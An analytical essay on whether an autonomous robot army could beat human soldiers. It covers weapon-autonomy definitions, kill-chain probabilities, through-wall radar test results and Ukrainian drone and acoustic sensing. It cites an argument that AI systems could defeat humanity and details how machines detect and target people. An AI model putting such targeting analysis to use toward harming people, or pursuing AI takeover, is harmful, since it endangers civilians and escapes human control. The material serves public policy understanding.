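# Sensing, mobility, reaction and precision: what an autonomous robot force would need to defeat humans

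## What a robot force would have to do

A robot force here means a hypothetical army of machines that finds, reaches and attacks people without human operators. No state has one, but parts of it exist, and the war in Ukraine has brought many of them into daily use. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of that war. It says today's uncrewed machines depend on a continuous link to a human operator, who flies or drives them, finds the target and fires the weapon.

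There is some evidence that machines can outperform human soldiers in sensing, mobility, reaction and precision separately. It is much less clear whether one machine can do all four in sequence against people who are trying to stop it, or what "beating humans" would mean if it did. Radar can detect people behind a wall, and cameras and microphones can pick them out from a long way off. Legs, tracks and rotors can carry a machine over ground that would stop or exhaust an infantryman. A computer can respond before a person notices that anything has happened, and its aim doesn't shake. The case that a robot force could beat human soldiers rests on combining these abilities in one machine and building a great many of them.

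### Three claims that are easy to run together

The least ambitious claim is that a few machines could win a firefight against a few soldiers by killing them or driving them off. The fight lasts minutes and covers a few hundred metres, so one battery charge and one load of ammunition may be enough, and losing half the machines matters little.

Taking and holding ground is much harder. The force has to cross whatever lies in front of the position and search trenches and cellars for people hiding there. Then it has to stay through bad weather and counterattacks, with a steady supply of power and spare parts. Holding ground also involves routine work, such as digging, guarding prisoners and telling farmers from scouts. Ukraine has reported that robots alone captured positions, but people were steering those robots.

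To defeat humanity as a whole, a robot force would have to beat armies, air forces and nuclear-armed states, keep doing so across continents for months or years, and run its own mines, factories and power stations while people attacked them. Better robot soldiers may not be the main worry, since the writer Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI systems could defeat humanity does not depend on machines outfighting infantry.

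Evidence for one of these claims only partly supports the others. A force could win every firefight and still lose a village when its batteries ran down. It could also take the village despite losing most of its firefights, if it replaced its losses faster than the defenders replaced theirs.

### Remote control, partial autonomy and autonomous weapons

The word "robot" also covers machines that differ in who picks the target. The Congressional Research Service (2026), the US Congress's research staff, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Analysts often use the American definition from *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the Pentagon had dropped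 the word "human" before "operator" when it revised the 2012 version, but the new glossary still defines an operator as a person.

Remote control is the opposite case. An operator who is not on board actively controls the platform, over a radio, satellite or cable link.

Most of the interesting machines fall in between. The Pentagon calls them semi-autonomous weapons, and this account calls their level of autonomy partial. Such a weapon may search for possible targets, track them, rank the ones already chosen, decide when to fire and steer itself over the last stretch, as long as a person has selected the individual target or the specific group of targets. Under the directive, a specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a weapon sent to hunt for any tank of a given model is autonomous, even if a person chose the model.

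The American categories of weapon autonomy depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, with technical sophistication secondary, according to the Congressional Research Service. A quite limited weapon can therefore be autonomous. The Pentagon's definition includes supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against a sudden mass of incoming weapons, and the Pentagon exempts these from its special senior review as long as they engage objects rather than people. A weapon can thus qualify as autonomous with much less capability than a robot force would need.

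American policy does not forbid such weapons either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explained that, contrary to common belief, the Defense Department's directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 revision keeps the looser requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

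The wording may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to produce an updated directive, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions rather than starting again. The analysts at CSIS want the definition to cover the software that commands a group of weapons as well as the weapons themselves. That matters for a robot force because if a program assigns targets to five hundred simple drones, the force as a whole selects and engages targets without a person, even though no single drone does.

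Practice may be moving the same way. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quoted a passage about systems in which AI would initiate actions and people would monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not currently select or strike targets by itself.

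Even specialists cause confusion by using these terms loosely. *Defining Autonomy* says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a weapon platform, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. Both claims can be true if the first refers to machines that plan and carry out a whole mission and the second to drones that pick their own targets near the end of a flight, but readers have to make that distinction themselves.

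### Why a remotely controlled robot is weak evidence

Suppose a tracked robot with a machine gun drives up to a trench and the soldiers inside surrender. If a person drove it by video link, the episode was a good test of the tracks, motor, gun mount and radio, but the operator distinguished a soldier from a coat hanging on a post, noticed the wire across the path, found a way round when the robot got stuck, and understood what raised hands meant. An autonomous robot would need software to do all of this, and the surrender is no evidence that such software exists.

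People still operate most ground robots at the front remotely, Jacob Parakilas of RAND Europe observed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*. Any autonomous functions these robots have tend to be narrow, such as highlighting enemy positions on a screen, and seldom include driving. FPV drones, which are small aircraft that pilots fly through onboard cameras, also need a team. CSIS counts three to six people for a single strike: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

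The failures of remotely controlled robots are also weak evidence against autonomous ones. Jamming, bad weather or a hill can break a radio link. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range, and a blast or rough ground can cut it. A robot that needed no operator would not stop for any of these reasons, although it might still get lost if it relied on satellite navigation and the enemy jammed the signal.

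Remote operation tests a robot's hardware, showing how far it can drive, what it can carry, how much damage it survives and how often it breaks down. An autonomous version would have the same physical limits.

### The engagement chain

To affect a target, a machine has to complete several steps in order: detect something, identify it as a target, reach it or get within range, hit it, and have the intended effect. If any step fails, the attack fails. The chance of completing the whole chain is therefore a product:

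P(success) = P(detect) × P(identify) × P(reach) × P(hit) × P(effect)

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds *given that the earlier ones did*. For example, P(hit) is the chance of hitting a target that the machine has already detected, identified and reached.

In a hypothetical case, a machine with a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of five steps has about a 0.59 chance of completing all five (0.9⁵), so it fails about two times in five. If the chance of success at any one step drops to 0.3, the overall chance drops to about 0.2.

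| Invented case | Chance that one machine completes the chain | Machines needed for a 90% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps at 0.9 | 0.59 | 3 |
| Four steps at 0.9, one at 0.3 | 0.20 | 11 |
| Four steps perfect, one at 0.3 | 0.30 | 7 |
| Four steps at 0.9, the weak one raised to 0.6 | 0.39 | 5 |

The bottom two rows show that making the four good steps perfect helps less than bringing the bad one up to mediocre. If identification is the weak step, a demonstration of superb aim or very fast reactions is therefore weak evidence of how well the whole machine would perform.

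The best counterargument for the robot force, shown in the right-hand column, is that weak machines can succeed if there are enough of them. A cheap drone that fails four times in five may still be worth sending. But the figures in that column hold only if the machines fail independently. If all eleven run the same software and the same decoy fools it, they fail together, and sending eleven is barely better than sending one.

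Filling in the formula with a detection rate from one trial and a hit rate from another doesn't work, because the rates may come from different conditions and cover different stages of the chain. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* put the range of target-recognition software at about 1 kilometre on average in combat and up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions. Combining the 2-kilometre figure with a hit rate from the front line would mix optimal conditions with combat. A hit rate for drones that a pilot has already pointed at a truck leaves out detection and identification. It may also already include the drones that crashed on the way, in which case multiplying it by a separate rate for reaching the target counts those crashes twice.

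Multiplying the two figures can mislead even when both are sound averages. Suppose a sensor detects people 90 percent of the time at night and 30 percent by day, and the vehicle carrying it gets through 30 percent of the time at night and 90 percent by day. Over equal numbers of days and nights, each averages 60 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 36 percent. The true rate is 27 percent, because either the sensor or the vehicle is always performing badly. If both did well at night and badly by day, the true rate would be 45 percent. The averages are the same in both cases, so only a test of the whole machine would reveal the difference.

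### Countermeasures

All of these probabilities also depend on the opponent. A radio link that works nearly every time may hardly work at all once somebody switches on a jammer. The US Department of Defense requires testing to give confidence that its autonomous weapons will function "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and its list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor or receiver false signals) and decoys. If the countermeasures it expects from an enemy change substantially, a weapon that has already passed senior review may need another review.

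Machines adapt as well. Ukrainian developers told CSIS that recognition software can identify some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but that it needs a continual supply of new battlefield data because the other side keeps refining its methods. A success rate therefore describes performance at one point in a changing contest. If nobody in the trial was trying to defeat the machine, the rate is probably best read as a rough upper limit for that version, and considered alongside what a frightened, inventive person with a few days to prepare could do to lower it.

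### The human baseline

Judging whether a robot outperforms a human requires a human baseline. The following are round figures for a fit young adult, useful mainly for scale.

- **Eyesight.** Normal vision separates details about one sixtieth of a degree apart, or roughly 30 centimetres at a distance of 1 kilometre. A standing man at that range is about six such details tall and fewer than two wide. An observer may well notice him moving but will struggle to tell a rifle from a shovel. Darkness, smoke and foliage shorten the distance sharply, and a wall ends it.
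- **Pace under load.** A soldier carrying 30 kilograms manages about 4 kilometres an hour on a road and perhaps half that over broken ground, for something like 20 to 30 kilometres in a day.
- **Reaction time.** Pressing a button when a light comes on takes about a fifth to a quarter of a second. Choosing between several responses takes longer, and deciding whether a half-seen figure is an enemy can take seconds.
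- **Endurance.** Soldiers on foot can carry food for two or three days. Water usually runs out first, since a person needs several litres a day and each litre weighs a kilogram. Judgement deteriorates after a night or two without sleep.

Humans also have weaknesses that don't fit on such a list. The Ukrainian officers and manufacturers who spoke to CSIS said they wanted people out of direct combat because of fatigue, stress, bad weather and the inability to absorb data from many sensors at once. Armies also put great effort into recovering their people, while a robot force could leave its wrecks behind. The rescue of the two crew members of an American F-15E lost over Iran in April 2026 involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS's analysis.

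Parakilas notes in Homeland Security News Wire that infantry can climb, jump and wade past obstacles, unaided and under combat loads, in ways that robots still can't match. Comparing robots with unaided soldiers also understates human strength, because real soldiers have night-vision goggles, vehicles, artillery and drones. Any sensor or motor good enough for a robot force is also available to the people fighting it.

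## Detecting people through walls: the US police radar tests of 2014

People can't see through walls, so a machine could clearly outdo an unaided soldier at finding people behind them. Handheld radars can already do this, and some American police units carry them. Huffman, Hayes and Ericson (2014) measured how well these radars work and reported the results in *Through-the-Wall Sensors (TTWS) for Law Enforcement*, written for the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the US Department of Justice. According to Lewis, in *Through-the-wall sensors advance tactical awareness*, this was the first evaluation of its kind for criminal justice, and it took place in a controlled real-world setting rather than a laboratory. The devices tested are now at least twelve years old, so the results are best read as history, although the physics behind the devices hasn't changed.

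### How the radar works

A through-wall radar sends out a radio signal. Part of it passes through the wall, bounces off whatever is in the room and returns through the wall to a receiver. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, so an echo that arrives after a time t comes from an object at range

R = ct / 2

A person 10 metres away returns an echo after about 67 billionths of a second.

The wall, floor and furniture also return echoes, often much stronger than a person's, and the radar distinguishes the person by movement. Something moving towards the device slightly raises the frequency of the echo, and something moving away lowers it (the Doppler effect). Gao (2025) uses another method in *Through-the-Wall Radar Human Activity Recognition WITHOUT Using Neural Networks*, subtracting each echo from the next so that echoes from stationary objects cancel out.

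These radars can detect a person from very small movements. The Range-R, one of the devices in the NIJ tests, works at about 3.3 gigahertz (GHz), where each wave is 9 centimetres long. A chest that rises by 5 millimetres shortens the signal's round trip by 1 centimetre, about a ninth of a wave, which the receiver can detect. In a companion report on possible uses, Ericson, Hayes and colleagues (2014) say that such radars can often detect breathing or swaying through 6 inches (15 centimetres) or more of common building materials.

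Lower frequencies generally penetrate walls better, as Huffman and Ericson explain in *Through the Wall Sensors for Law Enforcement*, a 2012 market survey, but they locate objects less precisely and make small Doppler shifts harder to measure. Many devices therefore spread their signal over a wide band of frequencies. A radar can separate two objects by distance only if one is at least c/2B farther away than the other, where c is the speed of light and B is the width of the band. For Gao's experimental radar, which has a bandwidth of 2 GHz, that distance is 7.5 centimetres.

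Solid metal of any thickness blocks the signal at all of these frequencies, which largely rules out searching vehicles and metal-sided mobile homes. In a best-practice guide for police, Hayes and Ericson warn that even the thin metal backing on some insulation blocks it. Steel reinforcing bars and chicken wire can also stop the signal, depending on their spacing. They put the practical limit for ordinary walls at about 12 inches (30 centimetres) thick.

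### Limits on range and resolution

The signal spreads out on its way to a person, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. Each spreading weakens it with the square of the distance, so the power of the echo falls with the fourth power:

P(echo) ∝ 1 / R⁴

Doubling the range therefore takes sixteen times the transmitted power. The signal also crosses the wall twice. If each crossing costs L decibels, the maximum range shrinks to a fraction

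R(wall) / R(open) = 10^(−2L/40) = 10^(−L/20)

A wall that weakens the signal by 10 decibels lets through a tenth of its power. The signal crosses the wall twice, so only a hundredth remains, and the radar's range falls to 32% of its range in the open. A radar that detects people 20 metres away in the open would manage about 6 metres through such a wall. Recovering the lost range would take a hundred times the power, if the receiver's own noise is the main problem. Indoors, unwanted echoes are often a worse problem, and a stronger signal strengthens them too.

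Not every wall is so costly. Do, Triwidyastuti and Kurt (2026), in *Inverse Maxwell-Based Wall-Aware OFDM-ISAC for Slow-Moving Target Sensing*, simulated a layered wall 25 centimetres thick at 5.8 GHz. It cost 9.56 decibels for both crossings together, which would leave about 58 percent of the open-air range. The wall also slows the signal, so objects behind it appear too far away, by roughly

extra range = d(√ε − 1)

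where d is the wall's thickness and ε is its relative permittivity, a measure of how much the material slows radio waves. For the simulated wall the error is about 30 centimetres. Subtracting a constant corrected it almost as well as a full electromagnetic model did, but the constant has to come from somewhere, and a robot outside an unfamiliar house may not know what the wall contains.

Direction is harder to measure than distance. The smallest sideways separation that a radar can resolve is roughly

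sideways blur ≈ λR / D

where λ is the wavelength and D the width of the antenna. At 2 GHz the wavelength is 15 centimetres, so an antenna half a metre wide blurs everything across 15 metres at a range of 50 metres. That is as wide as many houses. The same radar could place a person to within centimetres in depth without showing which room they were in. Moving up to 10 GHz would reduce the blur to 3 metres, but the wall would usually absorb more of the signal.

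### The devices and the walls

The engineers tested four devices. The Range-R, made by L-3 Communications, weighed about half a kilogram, cost $6,000 and displayed the distance to one moving or breathing target. Camero-Tech's Xaver 100 was about as small and cost $9,000, though the tests used a pre-production model. The same company's Xaver 400 cost $47,500 and weighed about 3 kilograms, but had four antennas and could draw a map. The fourth device, ASTIR, was an AKELA prototype that NIJ had funded. It needed a separate computer and power supply, and AKELA designed it to work at a standoff distance, with a gap between the sensor and the wall.

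In each series a volunteer stood still, first facing the device, then sideways to it, then facing away. He also walked parallel to the wall and at right angles to it. The engineers recorded whether the device found him, how long it took and the error in the distance it reported. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over each device's display modes.

| Wall | Range-R, against the wall | Xaver 100, against the wall | Xaver 400, against the wall | Xaver 400, at a distance | ASTIR, at a distance |
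|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinder block | 58 | 47 | 87 | 44 | 84 |
| Pressed-wood board | 80 | 53 | 100 | – | – |
| Office cubicle panel | 100 | 93 | 83 | – | – |
| Glass | 60 | 73 | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Drywall on metal studs | 80 | 61 | 97 | 40 | 80 |
| Vinyl siding | 67 | 73 | 93 | 47 | 60 |
| Brick | 70 | 53 | 90 | 30 | 30 at 12 m, 80 at 30 m |
| Wood siding | 80 | 53 | 100 | – | – |

Averaged equally across all eight walls, the Xaver 400 found its target 94 percent of the time when placed against the wall, the Range-R 74 percent and the Xaver 100 63 percent. On the five walls where the engineers also tested the Xaver 400 from further back, its average fell from 93 percent against the wall to 48 percent.

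The effect of the material was less predictable. The hand-held devices had the most trouble with cinder block, probably because it is dense, thick and sometimes damp, but ASTIR had its best result with it. Glass was surprisingly among the worst materials for the Range-R. Huffman and colleagues suggest that the glass door may have blocked the frequencies of the Range-R and ASTIR more than those of the two Xavers.

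### The brick garage

One test site was a two-car garage. Its side wall had two windows and was about 20 centimetres thick, with layers of brick, wooden studs, insulation and drywall. The engineers held the devices against the wall while the volunteer stood or walked inside, 4 or 8 metres away.

The Range-R found the man in all 12 trials in which he walked and in 9 of the 18 in which he stood still. With only 18 standing trials, the true rate for a standing man could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The Xaver 100 found him 83 percent of the time when he moved and 33 percent when he didn't. The Xaver 400 found him in 90 percent of 31 trials, and it made little difference whether he moved.

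The engineers then moved the Xaver 400 back to 12 metres from the wall, which put the volunteer 16 or 19 metres from the device. He stood in much the same part of the garage as before, but an echo from 16 metres is 256 times weaker than one from 4 metres. The device detected him in 9 of 30 trials, and in its "High Penetration" mode it failed all ten times. ASTIR, which AKELA had built for this kind of work, also succeeded in only 3 of 10 trials.

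When Huffman and colleagues moved ASTIR back to 30 metres, its detection rate rose from three in ten trials to eight in ten, even though the echo should have been sixteen to twenty times weaker. They suggest that from further away the signal passed through the windows at a better angle, giving it a more direct path into the garage. If so, the result is little evidence of how well ASTIR detects people through brick. The improvement could also be due to chance. If ASTIR worked equally well at both distances, a gap that large would still appear about 7 percent of the time.

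Detection was also slow for use in a fight. The average time with the device against the garage wall was 11 seconds for the Xaver 400, 14 for the Range-R and 21 for the Xaver 100, and the standoff tests took 12 to 15 seconds. Across all the walls, the devices averaged 8 to 13 seconds when placed against the wall. Hayes and Ericson advise taking measurements at several points along a wall, because studs and pipes can hide a person. Three ten-second scans on each of ten walls would take five minutes, plus the time needed to move between them.

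Detecting a person inside a whole house was harder than detecting one through a single wall. The engineers set up ASTIR outside a house while the volunteer walked from the garage through the living areas and two upstairs bedrooms. The radar never detected him there behind more than one barrier. In a training building it did detect a man through two walls of pressed-wood board, but from only 3 metres away. In another training building, from 30 metres, it lost him behind a heavy wooden staircase. It detected him again upstairs, where his radar "shadow" on the back wall was stronger than his own echo. The operators said that if they hadn't watched him arrive, they might have concluded that two people were in the room.

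The tests leave open whether the devices can tell an occupied room from an empty one. The operators knew where the volunteer was and what he was doing, which Huffman and colleagues see as a possible source of bias when a person has to interpret a chart, though not when the device announces a detection by itself. They recommended double-blind trials that included empty rooms, but their centre lacked the resources to run them. Automatic devices need empty-room trials too, because a detector that announced a person behind every wall would have had a 100 percent detection rate in these tests. Hayes and Ericson list fans, curtains, trees and pets as things that can trigger a false alarm, along with the operator's own colleagues moving behind the device.

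### What has changed since 2014

Camero-Tech's literature gave the forthcoming production version of the Xaver 100 a range of 20 metres, up from 8 for the model in the tests. Armies can also use more power and larger antennas than American police, whom the Federal Communications Commission limits to certified devices. A newer military radar may therefore do much better at the garage wall than any of the four tested, but a manufacturer's stated range is weak evidence of that, because the stated ranges of the three commercial devices in the 2014 tests assumed no wall. Under the fourth-power law, extra range also requires a disproportionate increase in power, and more power does not help radar see through metal.

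Putting the radar on a robot or drone could help it find the direction of an echo more precisely. A drone that flies 5 metres along the front of a building can combine its echoes as if it had an antenna 5 metres wide, which would cut the 15-metre blur in the earlier example to 1.5 metres or less. This technique, synthetic aperture radar, works best on things that stay still, and the person inside may be walking about. The drone's own movement also makes the furniture appear to move, so subtracting one echo from the next no longer removes it. Hayes and Ericson tell police not to move their devices during a scan. Software can correct for the drone's motion if it knows the flight path precisely enough, but a gust of wind moves a small drone much further than a breath moves a chest. A ground robot has to reach the wall, but it can then stop and press the sensor against it, which makes scanning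 easier.

Progress has been more visible in recognising what a person behind a wall is doing. A walking person's arms and legs move at different speeds from the torso, so each adds its own Doppler shift, and software can learn the pattern. Gao reviews earlier systems with accuracies between about 93 and 99.7 percent, including one that distinguished 15 activities in a kitchen.

Gao's own experiment shows how favourable the conditions can be in this research. The radar made four-second recordings of people 1 to 4 metres away through a single wall 12 centimetres thick. The software chose from twelve labels, including walking, punching, sitting down and an empty room. It would have to assign one of these even to someone doing something else, such as crawling or carrying a child. The examples it matched against came from the same collection of recordings as the test cases. A high score in such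 a test is good evidence that the echoes contain information about posture and movement, but much weaker evidence that software could extract it through an unfamiliar wall with several people in the room.

Wi-Fi sensing uses signals that are often already in the building. People reflect and block Wi-Fi as they move, which changes the strength and timing of the signal at each of its frequencies. Software is trained to associate these changes with a person's presence, gestures or breathing. In their survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat Wi-Fi sensing mainly as a threat to privacy and point out that a thief could find an empty house by monitoring its Wi-Fi.

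The walls and furniture of a room shape the signal as much as the person does, which is a drawback for a robot force. Software trained in one room may fail in another, or in the same room after the furniture has been moved. Han and colleagues describe radio sensing in general as sensitive to its environment and dependent on data. The simulation by Do and colleagues, which also uses a communication signal for sensing, assumes a known wall and 32 reference measurements taken without the target, and a robot arriving at an unfamiliar house has neither. The occupants can also switch off the router, and in a war the power may already be off.

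The people inside can also deliberately interfere with the sensors. Ericson and colleagues list aluminium foil over the windows as one method, and Han and colleagues describe attackers who jam or spoof radio sensors. An oscillating fan might work as a decoy against a simple motion detector.

### Telling a fighter from a child

Detecting that somebody is in a room is the easiest task, and through-wall radar can often do it. Locating them is less reliable. At the garage, the Xaver 400 placed the volunteer 6 percent too far away on average, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The Xaver 100 in its normal mode placed him 71 percent too close, so a man 8 metres away would have appeared to be little more than 2 metres away. Counting people is also difficult. The Range-R reports only one distance at a time, and Hayes and Ericson say that devices with a map can typically follow no more than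 three people at once.

None of these techniques can identify the person detected. The radars in the NIJ tests show a person only as a distance, a trace on a chart or a mark on a map, not as an image. A child usually returns a weaker echo than an adult, but distance or a damp wall also weakens an adult's echo. Breathing rate might help, since small children breathe faster than adults, but frightened adults also breathe fast. A rifle reflects radio waves well, but at these resolutions its echo would probably merge with that of the person holding it. Activity recognition might distinguish someone walking from someone lying down, but this would not distinguish a fighter from a hostage, since either could be doing both at different times.

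In the engagement chain, through-wall radar makes a machine more likely to detect people but does little to help identify them. Suppose a house contains one fighter and five civilians, and a machine detects all six perfectly. If it can't tell them apart, it has a one in six chance of picking the fighter. It would probably need a clear camera view to do better, and getting one usually means moving to a door or window and exposing itself to whoever is inside.

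## Finding people at a distance: Ukraine's drones and listening posts

Outdoors, cameras can find people kilometres away, whereas the through-wall radars worked over tens of metres at best. But cameras need a clear line of sight, and the person has to fill enough of the picture to be recognisable. Ukraine has spent years working within both limits against an enemy trying not to be seen.

### Line of sight

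The curve of the earth sets the outer limit. By Pythagoras' theorem, a sensor at height h above smooth ground has its horizon at a distance

d = √(2rh) ≈ 3.57√h

where r is the earth's radius. The second form gives d in kilometres when h is in metres. A camera 2 metres up, on a ground robot, has a horizon 5 kilometres away, and a drone at 100 metres has one 36 kilometres away. Because of the square root, the drone must climb four times as high to see twice as far. A standing person sticks up above the horizon, which adds between 4 and 5 kilometres.

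Trees, houses and folds in the ground usually block the view long before that. A drone at 100 metres looking past a row of 10-metre trees 1 kilometre away cannot see the first 110 metres of ground behind them. The robot with the 2-metre camera can see none of the ground behind them. To see the floor of a trench 2 metres deep and 1 metre wide from the side, a drone has to look down at more than 63 degrees, so at a height of 100 metres it must come within 50 metres horizontally. A drone searching for people who are hiding therefore has to fly almost directly over them.

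### Pixels on the target

The number of pixels that an object covers is

n = s / (Dθ)

where s is the object's size, D its distance and θ the angle that each pixel spans. If θ is 0.1 milliradian, a pixel covers 10 centimetres at 1 kilometre. A person 1.7 metres tall is then 17 pixels high and about 5 wide, roughly three times the detail that the naked eye gets.

The number of pixels needed depends on the task. Detecting means noticing that something is there, recognising means telling what kind of thing it is (a person rather than a deer), and identifying means telling which one (a soldier rather than a farmer). In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army engineer, measured how much detail observers needed for each. His rule of thumb, converted to pixels across the narrowest side of the target, gives these ranges for a camera with 0.1-milliradian pixels.

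| Task (half of attempts succeed) | Pixels across | Person, 0.5 m wide | Vehicle, 2.5 m high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2 | 2.5 km | 12.5 km |
| Recognise | 8 | 0.6 km | 3.1 km |
| Identify | 13 | 0.4 km | 1.9 km |

Johnson tested people looking at images, so software may need more or fewer pixels. The ratios are probably more useful. The camera can detect a person six times further away than it can identify one, and each of these distances is five times longer for a vehicle.

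A longer lens improves the detail but narrows the view. A picture 1,920 pixels wide at 0.1 milliradian per pixel covers 11 degrees, so the camera needs 33 pictures to cover a full circle. FPV pilots need a wide view to steer by. If a pilot's camera spreads 120 degrees over 720 pixels, a person 1 kilometre away is less than one pixel tall.

Heat cameras record the infrared radiation that everything gives off, so they need no light. They usually have fewer pixels than daylight cameras, but a warm body against cold ground can stand out even when it is only a pixel or two across, so they are better at detecting people than at identifying them. A project manager at the drone maker TAF Industries compared day and night reconnaissance in RBC-Ukraine's *Розробник БпЛА пояснив, як машинний зір знижує навантаження на операторів розвіддронів*. By day, operators can study the landscape in detail, but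 nets and terrain easily hide vehicles. At night, most of the detail disappears, but running engines, dugouts and groups of infantry become very conspicuous. People stand out less to a heat camera on a hot afternoon, when the ground may be as warm as skin.

### Recognition software and the Delta map

Automatic target recognition software searches the image for people and vehicles. Its range used to be 300 metres. In March 2025, CSIS reported an average of about 1 kilometre in combat and a maximum of 2 kilometres in optimal conditions. Those figures come from interviews, and CSIS doesn't give separate ranges for people and vehicles. By the pixel arithmetic, a truck at 2 kilometres is much easier to recognise than a man at 1 kilometre.

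One product behind these figures is ZIR, a drone module about the size of a bar of soap. It can lock on to targets from 1 kilometre away, and its listed target types include infantry, tanks and civilian cars. More recently, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex claimed a longer range in Telegraph India's *‘No way without AI’*. He said that if he placed his marker near a car from 2 to 3 kilometres away, the guidance would adjust to the car by itself. This is one pilot's account of attacking a vehicle he had already found.

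People and software on the ground do most of the searching, examining video from many drones. Ukraine's forces combine the results in Delta, which puts drone footage, radio intercepts, satellite images and other reports on one digital map. Volunteers began developing it after 2014 because sightings reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time the guns could fire.

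*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes Delta at work in an underground command post that the two visited for The New York Times. The software drew green frames around Russian equipment, blue ones around Ukrainian forces and orange ones where it was hard to tell the two apart. A red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, which put a marker on every nearby unit's map, and within minutes three attack drones were on their way. The first missed. The software helped detect the soldier and shared his location, but people remained responsible for the rest.

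A chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told the two reporters that the time between reporting a position and firing the first shells had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. A person walking at 4 kilometres an hour covers 1.3 kilometres in 20 minutes but only about 270 metres in four, so the area where they could be is 25 times smaller. Delta can also connect sightings that mean little separately, which in one case exposed a hidden artillery crew.

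Ukrainian units recorded more than 200,000 drone hits in the DELTA combat system in June 2026, nearly double January's figure, and they add over 8 million objects to its map each month, according to *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system*, Censor.NET's report of defence ministry figures. The hits include equipment, shelters and enemy drones as well as people, and the count doesn't measure how many targets went unnoticed. The volume of video is less certain. Censor.NET reported more than 75,000 streams a day, while UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, published in October 2026, reported more than 50,000 a month. Both figures come from the ministry, so they presumably count different things.

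Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* that Avengers, the recognition software built into Delta, identifies 70 percent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video and takes 2.2 seconds to detect one. The claim dates from 2025, and UNITED24 Media was still repeating it in October 2026. It doesn't cover infantry, and the ministry gave no false alarm rate. A second look would raise the share found to 91 percent only if the misses were independent, and a tank under a good camouflage net is likely to be just as hard to see the second time.

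### Listening for aircraft

Microphones can detect aircraft without a line of sight. Zvook is a Ukrainian network of listening stations, each with a microphone, a curved dish that concentrates sound on it, and a small computer that classifies the sound. According to CSIS, a station costs about $500 and can detect drones up to 4.8 kilometres away and cruise missiles up to 6.9 kilometres away. Bearings from several stations give an aircraft's position, course and speed. Microphones don't reveal their position because they emit nothing, and Ukraine can leave many of its radars off until Zvook raises an alert.

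Sound, however, takes 14 seconds to travel 4.8 kilometres, and an alert may take another 12 to appear in Delta. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers about 1.3 kilometres in that time, so the system has to predict where it will be. Coverage was also limited to roughly 20,000 square kilometres, a little over 3 percent of Ukraine, according to CSIS. NATO's *UAS Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection* (2026) praised such sensors for filling radar's gap at low altitude, but still listed wider coverage and protection against deception as unfinished work.

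Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense* gives a false alarm rate of 1.6 percent, citing Sergeant Marian Sulym, who operates the system. This could mean that about one alert in sixty is false. It could also mean that 1.6 percent of all harmless sounds trigger an alert, in which case a station that classified one sound every ten seconds would raise about 138 false alarms a day. The rate does not count aircraft that Zvook misses. Delta users receive a nine-second recording with each alert so they can check it.

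Small electric drones are much quieter. For these, Zvook's makers offer a separate front-line sensor with a declared range of 150 to 450 metres, according to UAS Vision's *Ukraine Develops Acoustic Detector for FPV Drones*. It can detect drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which emit no radio control signal to intercept. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Acoustic Detector for FPV Drones* reports that the makers advise placing one every 400 to 600 metres. At that spacing, a single line along 100 kilometres of front would need about 170 to 250 sensors.

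None of these systems finds a person on foot. CSIS notes that software can distinguish footsteps from other sounds. But a footstep is far quieter than an engine, and wind or shelling easily drowns it out. For a robot force, listening posts would be more of a threat than a help, because its drones would make noise and the people hiding from them could buy the same microphones.

### Hiding from cameras

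The simplest defence is to stay under cover. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Ukraine's AI Drones Aren't a Breakthrough Yet* (2025), Ukrainian soldiers said that AI targeting works best on flat, open ground and poorly in hills and forests. Towns cause similar problems, because a solid cellar roof blocks both daylight and heat cameras, and ordinary window glass blocks the long-wave infrared that most drone heat cameras use.

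Fog weakens the contrast between a person and the background, roughly by the factor

contrast left = e^(−3.9D/V)

where D is the distance and V is the visibility, the range at which only 2 percent of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 1 kilometre, 14 percent remains at 500 metres. Russian troops used fog to get into the city of Pokrovsk, according to Ukrainian officials cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russia switches to one-by-one infiltrations near Pokrovsk, hoping to slip past unnoticed* (2026). Heat cameras often do better in haze, but thick fog weakens their picture too.

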